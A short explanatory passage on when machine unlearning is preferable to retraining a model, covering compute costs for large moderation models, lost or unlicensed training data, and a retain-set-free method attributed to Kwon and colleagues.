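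Unlearning saves significant computing over retraining when fine-tuning itself takes a lot of computing, as it can for a moderation model with many billions of parameters, or when the failure comes from the pretraining text. A developer may also have lost the original training data, or no longer have permission to use it. She then can't retrain the model and needs a method that works without the retain set, such as the one by Kwon and colleagues, which so far has results only on images.
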